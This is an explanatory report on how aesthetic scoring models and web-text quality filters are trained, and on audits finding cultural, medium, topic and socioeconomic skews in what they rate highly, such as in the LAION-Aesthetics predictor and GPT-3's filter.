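# Aesthetic scoring models and what they teach about training AI on contested judgments of quality

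## How a model learns to score quality

An aesthetic scoring model takes an image or a piece of text and returns a single number for how good it is. Developers build one by collecting judgments from people, either ratings on a scale or choices between two items, and adjusting a neural network until its numbers match those judgments. The network can then score billions of items that no person has looked at. Computer vision researchers worked on the problem for decades before image generators became popular. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually treated it as a regression problem, in which a model predicts the number from the picture.

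This report calls any model that scores quality a scorer. An aesthetic predictor estimates the rating people would give an image, regardless of the prompt that produced it. A preference model learns from choices between outputs, typically two images generated from the same prompt. When scoring images, it usually takes the prompt as input along with the image. The rater pool is the people whose ratings or choices were used to train the scorer.

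### CLIP

Most image scorers start from a pretrained model, and many use CLIP. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At every training step, the encoders receive a batch of N images and their N captions, which can be paired in N × N ways, only N of them correct. Training raises the similarity of the embeddings in the correct pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion pairings. After enough steps, a photograph of a dog in snow and the words "a dog in the snow"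 have similar embeddings.

The captions CLIP trains on mention subjects, media and styles, so its embeddings contain a good deal of information about them. CLIP isn't trained to judge which pictures are good, but a small network on top of it can learn which of those features go along with high ratings.

### Fitting average ratings

People rate each image, say from 1 to 10, and the developer averages the ratings to get m. A network takes the image's embedding and returns a score s. The squared-error loss for the image is (s − m)², and the loss for the training set is the mean of these losses. If an image averages 7.2 and the network returns 5.2, the loss is 4. If the network returned 6.2, the loss would be 1. An optimiser changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

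It might seem that a developer could keep more information by skipping the averaging and training on every individual rating. With squared error this makes no difference to the target. For n ratings r of one image, with mean m:

sum of (s − r)² = n(s − m)² + sum of (r − m)²

The last term measures how much the raters disagreed. It does not contain s, so changing the network cannot affect it, and the best available score is still the mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when raters differ for reasons not captured in the model's inputs, least-squares regression converges to the expected value across raters.

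### Fitting choices

Raters use scales differently, and one person's 7 is another's 5. Choices avoid the difficulty. A rater sees outputs A and B and picks one, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, converts many such picks into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88, and three points 0.95.

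The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training procedure for language models, and the one for image models is much the same. The network scores both outputs separately. The formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the choice the rater actually made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the network scores A two points above B. The loss is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B. The training update to the gap is proportional to one minus the probability of the actual choice, so a surprising pick moves the scores much more than an expected one. Because predictions depend only on the differences between scores, adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A preference model's score of 20 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a predicted rating of 7 out of 10 has some.

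Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set of assumptions about raters that leads to the formula. Every output has a single true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to that utility and picks whichever output then comes out higher. The differences in bias follow the same bell-like curve, the logistic distribution, for every pair of outputs. Under these assumptions, raters who disagree are judging the same quantity with different amounts of noise. That is a reasonable way to treat disagreement caused by tiredness, but much less reasonable when people like different things. Sun and colleagues note that other assumptions yield the same formula, so a developer can use it without accepting these, but it still gives each item a single score.

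When raters have different preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, that score ranks items by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of an item's average probability of winning against the alternatives. This ranking can differ sharply from one based on average ratings. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off and would rather not see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of customers lose one unit of convenience from seeing the information and 20 percent gain ten units. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, so a model that fits ratings would favour showing it. Yet a Bradley–Terry model would score it about 1.4 points below the alternative, because 80 percent of choices go against it and each choice records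 only which option won, not by how much. One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a small group with extreme preferences cannot move the result as far as it can move an average.

### The main image scorers

Five image scorers recur in the research.

- The LAION-Aesthetics predictor (2022) fits average ratings from members of a photography competition site and from AI enthusiasts, as Taylor and colleagues document.
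- PickScore (2023) comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who used choices by visitors to their own image-generation web app.
- ImageReward (2023) comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, who used rankings by annotators recruited through a data-annotation company.
- HPSv2 (2023) comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, who used 798,090 choices by a team of 57 contractors.
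- HPSv3 (2025) comes from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, who used 1.17 million comparisons by annotators and by users of the image generator Midjourney.

The LAION model is an aesthetic predictor, and the other four are preference models. With small adaptations, preference models can also learn from ties and rankings. Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties and trained their model with a target probability of 0.5 for each tied image. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, so a full ranking of nine images yields 36 comparisons.

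### Three uses

Filtering is the oldest of the common uses. A developer uses a scorer as a quality filter by scoring a large collection, setting a cut-off, and training a generator only on what lies above it. This turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision about each item. LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor, applied an early version of it to more than five billion web images. It released a subset of about 120 million with scores above 7, after removing images that other tools had flagged as probably watermarked or unsafe.

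Developers also use scorers to rank image generators. They give each generator the same prompts, score the outputs and compare the averages, which is far cheaper than paying people to judge the images. Public leaderboards such as LMArena use human votes instead. As *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes, visitors type a prompt, see images from two unnamed generators and pick one, and the site computes an Elo rating for each generator. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

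Despite the resemblance, a leaderboard score rests on many more comparisons than a preference model's score for a single output. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard for language models with 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per system. In the data for a preference model, a given output typically appears in one comparison, so its score has to come almost entirely from how similar the network's representation of it is to those of other outputs.

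In the remaining use, the preference model becomes a reward model, and the developer trains a generator to produce outputs that score highly. (The discussion of lost variety covers the mathematics.) Some methods leave the generator unchanged and optimise each output instead. One generates many images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Another adjusts the random noise from which an image generator starts, step by step, until the score rises. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and finds that the same few scorers are used across all the stages. A flaw in a scorer probably matters most when the scorer is used as a reward, because an optimiser can search for whatever the scorer overrates, while a filter can only choose among pictures that already exist.

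### Two images with the same average

Suppose ten people rate two images from 1 to 10. Image A gets a 5 from five people and a 6 from the other five. Image B gets a 1 from five people and a 10 from the other five. Both average 5.5, so a scorer that fits averages perfectly returns 5.5 for both.

That number is within half a point of every rater's score for A, but four and a half points away from every rater's score for B, so it represents nobody's opinion of B. The variance, which is the leftover term in the squared-error formula divided by the number of raters, is 0.25 for A and 20.25 for B. A quality filter with a cut-off at 6 discards both images, and one with a cut-off at 5 keeps both. Someone assembling inoffensive stock pictures would want A, and someone looking for work that at least some people love would want B, but neither can use the score to choose because it is the same for both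 images.

Collecting choices instead of ratings does not recover the information lost by averaging. If the same ten people choose between A, the bland image, and B, the divisive one, five pick each, and the fitted gap between their scores is zero. If we add an image C that everyone rates 7, C beats A every time but beats B only half the time, so the Borda order is C, B, A. If we instead add an image D that everyone rates 4, A beats D every time but B beats D only half the time, so the order is A, B, D. B ranks above or below A depending on the other image in the comparison set, though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

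The rating distribution, the full spread of ratings an item received, separates A from B. Some datasets keep it, including AVA, a 2012 collection of about 255,000 competition photographs with a median of 201 votes each. According to Taylor and colleagues, AVA's makers found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional, for instance in their technique. This evidence comes from one community of photographers, but it suggests that the spread can reflect the picture as well as the raters.

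### Why raters disagree

The ratings of image B do not show why the raters split. Some may have made an error, such as five people thinking that 1 was the top of the scale. The raters may have read the question differently, with half judging technical skill and half judging whether they would hang the picture on a wall. Or they may all have understood the question but had different values or tastes, with half of them loathing this kind of art.

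Researchers who study data labelling make similar distinctions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates errors, where the annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, and subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's values, feelings or beliefs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives "Berlin decided ..." as an example of an unclear task, because an annotator could defensibly label Berlin a place or an organisation until someone writes a rule. It also discusses items that lack context, such as a text with a reclaimed slur, where whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it.

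Image preference data is open to different interpretations. Mannering and colleagues compared the instructions behind several datasets. The instructions in the Pick-a-Pic app were to click the image the user personally preferred. ImageReward's annotators ranked images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and the instructions for the HPS series combined personal aesthetic appeal with fit to the prompt and image quality. An annotator shown a beautiful picture that matches only half the prompt has to decide which criterion matters more, and two annotators with identical taste could decide differently.

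A contested judgment is one on which informed and reasonable people still disagree after discussing it. For example, they may well disagree about whether heavy grain ruins or improves a photograph. Whether a generated hand has six fingers is not contested, even if some raters miss the extra one, because slips tend to disappear when someone points them out. Disagreements that come from misreading the question also tend to disappear when someone explains it. Taylor and colleagues say that much of AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, also deals with cases where people can reasonably disagree about how a model should behave.

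It is hard to say how much disagreement is of this kind, because datasets rarely record a discussion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets for language models, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30 percent of examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest were a mix of ambiguity and real differences of opinion. These categories also overlap in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that different groups of people can interpret an ambiguous phrase in systematically different ways, so disagreement that seems to come from the wording can also depend on who the raters are.

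Disagreement among raters calls for different remedies depending on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and unclear guidelines, but recording disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists retraining or filtering annotators as remedies for error, and better instructions for both ambiguity and subjectivity. If every rater is told that heavy grain is a defect, the scores for grainy photographs will converge, but the raters will be applying the taste of whoever wrote the instructions.

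## The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, its raters and its selections

One person's taste can enter a scorer through the rating instructions or through the choice between finished models. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a good example of the second. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded LAION in 2021, built it on his own, and it selected the training images for the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues used a blog post, code and data repositories, and an unlisted ten-minute video they found through LAION's Discord chat server to work out how he built it. They also audited the results by looking at what the predictor selected from the web and running it on some 330,000 images of art.

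### Three sets of ratings

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the predictor as estimating how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. The first version was trained on about 5,000 rated AI-generated images. For the second, the one in general use, he combined three sources totaling 428,632 images.

| Source | Images | Share of training images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
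|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012) | 255,530 contest photographs | 60% | Members of the contest site DPChallenge | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 web images, for judging lettering | 6% | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

AVA's makers scraped DPChallenge's photographs and votes without asking its members. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers and found that 95 percent of the 41 who gave a location were in the US, Canada or Europe. Their list also covers the years after AVA, but DPChallenge's membership was probably similar in the 2000s because it was an English-language hobby site.

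The second source came from John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He ran a Discord bot that let volunteers generate and rate images. According to the bot's documentation, JD-P's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, the purpose was to train models that steer generated images towards human preferences. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings. Pressman warned in his notes on the dataset that the participants were mostly western AI developers and hobbyists, and that their feedback would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

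Schuhmann included each dataset once because the results looked best to him that way. The predictor learns from each image's average rating, so every image counts equally, however many people rated it. AVA contains nearly 54 million votes, and the other two sources contain about 215,000 between them. At most 312 AI enthusiasts therefore supplied 0.4 percent of the ratings but 40 percent of the training targets. One volunteer's rating of a generated image counts as much as the average of 200 photographers' votes on a photograph. Training on 146,000 images largely cancels out the random noise in single ratings, but not a shared liking for fantasy art.

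### A network that reduces to a weighted sum

Schuhmann tried several small networks on top of CLIP. Such networks usually have a non-linear function between their layers, which lets them learn combinations of features, for example that a blurred background helps a portrait and hurts a picture of a circuit board. The predictor he chose has none. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, from a toolbox of image-quality measures, contains five linear layers in a row with nothing between them except dropout, a device that operates only during training. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, and several linear layers in a row can do nothing that a single one can't. The roughly 928,000 trained parameters therefore reduce to 769 numbers, one weight for each of the 768 numbers in the CLIP embedding plus a constant:

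score = w · x + b

Here x is the embedding, w the list of weights and b the constant. The code first scales every embedding to the same length, so the score depends only on the angle between the image's embedding and one fixed direction. Each feature in the embedding therefore has a fixed weight relative to every other. A blurred background changes the score by the same amount in a portrait as in a picture of a circuit board, except where CLIP's embedding already encodes the combination.

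Some of the more flexible networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear one because it gave, "in our subjective view", the most appealing results when it ranked images from LAION-5B, the web collection he wanted to filter. This choice is defensible because the training images were contest photographs, generated pictures and logos, and a network that fits those more closely might do worse on images from the wider web. Looking at the rankings is one way to check for this, though Schuhmann says in the video that he relied on his own judgment of the results.

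Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. This probably overstates his influence relative to the raters', because he chose among networks that had all learned from their ratings. But his choice does mean that the predictor is not simply the best available estimate of what those raters liked. He seems to have regarded it as provisional. In the video he encourages others to try larger datasets and newer versions of CLIP, and asks for volunteers to redo the data preparation because he had lost his own code. By January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

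### Contest votes and absolute ratings

The Simulacra and LAION-Logos volunteers gave each picture an absolute rating of how good it was. DPChallenge members instead vote on entries to a themed contest, such as one for skyscapes, and the average votes decide who wins. A 6 in that contest means something like "better than most of the other skyscapes", and it also reflects how well the photograph fits the theme. Votes can therefore be compared only within a contest.

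Suppose that entries to a skyscape contest average 5.8 and entries to a contest on fear average 5.0, though the photographers were equally good at both. The predictor has no information about the contest, but its embedding distinguishes open sky from a frightened face, so it can lower its error by adding most of a point for sky. Its score then reflects the mood of the theme as well as the photographer's skill. AVA's makers found that contests with negative emotional themes did tend to get lower votes.

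Pooling the sources creates the same problem on a larger scale. CLIP embeddings differ substantially between photographs, logos and AI-generated pictures. If the Simulacra volunteers rated their bot's output more generously than contest voters rated each other's photographs, the predictor would learn to give pictures higher scores for looking AI-generated.

A developer could subtract each contest's average before training, so that the network learns only how a photograph scored relative to others in its contest. That would remove the penalty on frightening subjects, but it would also remove any real preference people have for pictures of sky over pictures of fear. The developer can't tell from the votes alone how much of the gap between contest averages reflects such a preference.

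The exact wording of an absolute question may matter less. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) ran small crowdsourced experiments with 20 pictures of buildings and found no significant difference between asking people how much they liked an image and asking about its aesthetic value. Buildings are an easy case, though, because architects usually design them to please most passers-by.

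### What the cut-offs kept from the web

Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published overlapping subsets. (Their cut-offs are not on the same scale as the 7 and 8 that LAION used with the first version.)

| Cut-off | Images kept | Share of those scored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | about half |
| 5 | 600 million | about a quarter |
| 6 | 12 million | 1 in 200 |
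| 6.5 | 625,000 | 1 in 3,800 |

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion used the subset of images scoring 5 or above. Taylor and colleagues concentrate on the subset at 6.5 and above, because researchers often fine-tune generators on it and treat 6.5 as the threshold for high quality. Their main results therefore describe a much stricter selection than the one applied to Stable Diffusion's training data.

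Among images scoring 4.5 or higher, the 25 biggest sources are mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and blog hosts, which together supply about 36 percent of the images. Thirteen of them stay on the list when the cut-off rises to 6.5, but most of the new entries are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. The highest-scoring pictures are therefore often by people whose work competes with image generators.

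To study the content of the images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words about identity and calculated each word's pointwise mutual information, or PMI, with the high-scoring subset. PMI is the logarithm of the word's frequency in captions above the cut-off divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. If "harbour" appears in 1 percent of all captions and 2 percent of those above 6.5, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. The PMI is zero if a word is equally common in both, and negative if it is less common in the high-scoring subset.

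"Woman" and "women" together had the highest PMI of any identity term tested and the largest count, 15,706 images. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than chance would predict. Only 102 high-scoring captions contained "gay" or "gays", 20 mentioned lesbians, nine mentioned transgender people, two mentioned bisexual people and none mentioned non-binary people. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

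The terms "white" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, which means they appeared at 39 percent of the expected frequency if the logarithm is natural, or 52 percent if it is base 2. "Latino" appeared with 26 images where 50 to 67 would be expected, a gap too large to be due to chance. "White" appeared with 9,617 images, but its score is hard to interpret because the word usually describes something like a wall or a dress. Similarly, "African" can describe an elephant, and "men" appears in captions for men's shoes.

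Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a male gaze, a term from art criticism for pictures of women composed to please a male viewer. Offerman also notes that the highest-scoring images are mainly landscapes and portraits of women, which fits the caption counts. But the counts can't show whether a portrait of a woman scores higher than an otherwise identical portrait of a man, or whether captions that mention women tend to accompany portraits while those that mention men tend to accompany merchandise. Answering that requires matched pictures, which other researchers have used to test how scorers rate faces and skin tone. The comparison also starts at a score of 4.5, so it doesn't cover the half of the English-captioned images that the lowest cut-off had already removed.

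### Museum departments and the problem of medium

The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York publishes images of its public-domain works with details of artist, culture and medium. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 of these images, and 177 (0.07 percent) reached 6.5. All 177 showed works by western or Japanese artists, and none showed African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian art. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white, western tastes.

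Taylor and colleagues mention, but give less weight to, a rival explanation, that the predictor favours flat works over three-dimensional objects. All 177 images are of flat works: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a tempera painting and a piece of stained glass. Departments that consist mostly of objects, such as pots, statues and jewellery, do badly wherever the objects come from. The table gives ten of the museum's 19 departments, with percentages calculated from Taylor and colleagues' published counts.

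| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
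| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score in the museum, though it should be near the top if the predictor's scores mainly tracked closeness to the western canon. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The latter has no images scoring 6 or above, but at the European sculpture department's rate it would be expected to have about two, and would have none by chance about one time in seven. Islamic art has a lower median than European sculpture, but its share of images at 6 or above is more than three times as large.

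The way museums photograph objects may contribute, because the raters were judging pictures and most catalogue photographs of vases are dull. A Greek vase usually stands alone against a plain backdrop, much like a kettle in an online shop, and shops are among the sources whose share shrinks as the cut-off rises. A painting fills the frame and has its own light, depth and composition.

Medium is only part of the explanation, though. The Met's many Chinese and Indian paintings are also flat, but none is among the 177. Being flat and western isn't enough either, since only 0.7 percent of Drawings and Prints reach 6, a much smaller share than in Asian Art. Taylor and colleagues attribute the success of Japanese prints to a long western fascination with eastern art. Subject may matter as much. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, who account for 55 of the 177 images, are best known for landscapes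 in colour, and landscapes score well in every collection Taylor and colleagues tested.

The audit can't separate these explanations because each department combines medium, culture, period and style of photography. The museum's records would allow a better comparison, for instance among Persian, Chinese, Indian and Dutch paintings, or between African and European wood carvings. From the numbers, I think medium accounts for most of the gap between departments, and a cultural difference among flat works remains likely but unmeasured.

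A developer who filters with the predictor gets the same training set under either explanation. In 15 of the 19 departments the median is below 5, so the cut-off used for Stable Diffusion's first version would discard at least half of the images in each. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Recruiting raters from more countries would help with a cultural preference. If the problem is that vases score lower than sunsets, comparing vases with other vases would help more.

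### Realism or familiar scenery

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. Much of their evidence comes from WikiArt, a set of 81,444 images of mainly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 percent of the set but 73 percent of the images that the predictor scores at 6.5 or above. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scores as high as 6.

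The share of works scoring 6.5 or above varies enormously between artists. Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, has 208 of 214, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar subjects, has 168 of 170. Pablo Picasso has one of 762, and Andy Warhol and Salvador Dalí have none. Cortès and Blanchard account for much of the strong result for cityscapes, since they supply about 0.5 percent of WikiArt's images but roughly a sixth of its high-scoring ones.

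These figures support a weaker claim, that pictures of recognisable things score higher than abstract ones. They don't fit a preference for photorealism very well. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have a median score of 5.89, compared with 5.87 for Realist ones. Dalí painted impossible scenes in careful, lifelike detail, yet his median is below Picasso's. Hokusai and Hiroshige used outlines and areas of flat colour. At the Met, the Photographs department scores below European Paintings, though many of its photographs are old and monochrome, which may lower their scores.

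The high-scoring images would be more closely described as conventional scenery and portraiture. In a random sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected by eye, all 27 images scoring 6.5 or above showed landscapes or nature, cities, or people. They suggest that the large share of photographs in the training data may explain the high scores for realism. The simplest test of this explanation would be to fit the same weighted sum separately to AVA and to Simulacra, then run both versions on the Met's images. This would take very little compute because the model is so small.

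### Comparisons with people's ratings

Taylor and colleagues had no human ratings of the art they scored, so their audit shows what the predictor scores highly but not where its scores differ from people's preferences. Offerman compared the predictor's scores with crowdworkers' average liking for the 20 pictures of buildings. The scores explained about 24 percent of the variation in liking (a correlation of 0.49). They ranged only from 4.4 to 6.1 and stayed moderate even for pictures that people rated very high or very low.

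The training method causes some of that bunching. A network that can account for only part of the variation in ratings minimizes squared error by keeping its predictions closer to the average than the ratings are. A cut-off of 6.5 therefore selects far fewer images than it would if applied to people's ratings.

Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026), in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, found a weaker relationship. They tested four scorers on 1,000 images, about half of them photographs and nearly a quarter illustrations or anime. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The LAION predictor reached 0.29. Two newer scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, reached 0.43 and 0.45, and Baidu's own ERNIE-Image-Aes reached 0.74.

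The annotators came from fine arts, design and photography, many of them from Chinese art schools, and first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment. They saw two images at a time and picked the more aesthetically pleasing one. Each annotator worked through a separate tournament because the team found that mixing annotators within a tournament gave inconsistent results. Each round paired images with similar records.

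So the 0.29 reflects the difference between two rater pools as much as the predictor's error. A perfect predictor of what DPChallenge members and Discord volunteers like would score below 1 if Chinese art graduates have different tastes. Baidu also built both the benchmark and the winning scorer, using the same annotation method, which gives that scorer an advantage. The level of agreement between two of Baidu's annotators would be a useful yardstick for all four results.

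The ERNIE Team also report that the LAION predictor gives disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. The anime result counts against the idea that the predictor measures photorealism, but it comes from a handful of images the team picked to display each scorer's biases, whereas Taylor and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands. The two findings also use different standards, so an anime picture can score lower than a landscape and still higher than Baidu's annotators think it deserves.

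The team blame training data from AI-image communities, but that is at most part of the explanation, since those communities rated 40 percent of the training images and photographers rated the rest. It also can't easily explain the snapshots, which are photographs.

Baidu's pipeline for training its image generator sorts images into 10,000 categories, then uses the aesthetic score to decide which images within each category the generator trains on more often. A plain photograph of a pot is therefore compared mainly with other images in its category rather than with sunsets. The separation is only partial, because categories with higher average scores also get more weight.

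### Use in 2026

The ERNIE Team treats the LAION predictor as a baseline to beat, but it is still easy to find in other projects. IQA-PyTorch offers it as a ready-made measure of image quality, and Vision Data Curation's *Model Card for CLIP-based Aesthetic Predictor* describes a version adapted for selecting training data. Open-source code for training image generators by reinforcement learning includes it as a reward. One group that studied attacks on image generators also used it to report results, measuring the damage by the share of outputs that still scored above 6.5.

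The predictor's role in commercial generators is harder to trace because few developers disclose which filters they use. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for its early models, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it disclosed only that the training data included synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". The image company Krea has publicly criticised the predictor's biases.

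## Quality filters for language-model training text

Language models learn mostly from web text, much of which is adverts, menus, spam and lists of keywords. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers start from. Human raters could read only a tiny fraction of that, so developers clean the text with simple rules, such as dropping repetitive pages, and then often use a trained quality filter to choose among the remaining pages.

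### How a text filter learns

Many filters are small classifiers that the developer trains to tell exemplars, which are documents the developer regards as good, from ordinary web pages. A new page's score is the estimated probability that it came from the exemplars, and the developer keeps pages that score above a cut-off. Nobody rates individual pages, so the choice of exemplars matters in the same way as the choice of raters for an image scorer.

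OpenAI used books, Wikipedia and web pages linked from Reddit as exemplars when it filtered training text for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The DataComp-LM filter's exemplars are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Some come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the rest from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic examples for training AI assistants.

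Other filters learn to reproduce a language model's grades. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under the instructions, a page earns points one at a time, the first for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for coherently introducing concepts from the school curriculum, and the fifth for being outstanding material for teaching children. The team aimed at school level to keep Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages.

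Grading the whole web with a model as large as Llama 3 would be very expensive, so the team fitted a linear regression that predicts the grade from a text embedding. The score is therefore a weighted sum, like the LAION predictor's. The team rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This cut FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of already cleaned web text, to the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

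### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues asked whose writing the GPT-3 filter rated highly. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, as a logistic regression on short runs of words. Their copy correctly classified 92 percent of new text as either exemplar text or ordinary web text.

To compare the same kind of writing by people from different places, they then collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census and education records. In their main analysis, which covers 968 schools, they predict each newspaper's average score from characteristics of the school and its surroundings.

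School newspapers scored higher if the school was large, public or in an urban county, and if the area had expensive homes and many college graduates. Each effect is modest, but they add up. A doubling of home values goes with one extra percentage point, as does a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. On the published coefficients, the newspaper of a school with 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees, would average about 14 points more than that of a school with 250 students in a fully rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 20 percent have degrees.

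An article's subject makes a bigger difference than that. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The comparison of schools doesn't hold subject constant, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students chose to write about. Together, the school characteristics explain only 14 percent of the variation between newspapers. The schools were also not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

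OpenAI used the scores to weight a random draw of pages, so a low score reduced a page's chance of entering GPT-3's training data but did not rule it out.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing:

- **News.** They scored about 17,600 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups.
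- **Exam essays.** Among 12,100 essays from an English-language test, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question predicted the score far better. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate did very well, and essays on whether to travel in a group did badly.
- **Literature.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction and novels scored well. Poetry and plays scored below even fan fiction.

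In OpenAI's defense, it built the filter to remove junk, not to check facts or judge poems. Unreliable news sites write in the style of news, and a classifier that counts words can't check their claims. The poetry result is harder to excuse, because a developer who wants to remove spam has no reason to want less poetry. The filter gave poems and plays lower scores just because they look unlike most of the text in Wikipedia, news and novels.

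### Whose web pages the filters remove

School newspapers are a narrow sample of writing. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. From these descriptions they extracted the site's topic, its country and, for individuals, the owner's occupation and other social roles. They ran ten filters on another page from each site, six for quality and four that keep only English text.

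One simulation removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages under most of the filters. If scores were unrelated to occupation, each occupation would lose about 10 percent of its pages. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of realtors'. In a second simulation, which kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of all pages, the same filter kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers'.

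The groups a filter favours depend on its exemplars. A filter trained only on Wikipedia favoured sopranos, conductors and self-described laureates, while one trained only on pages linked from Reddit favoured game developers, game designers and data scientists. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters may largely select for topic.

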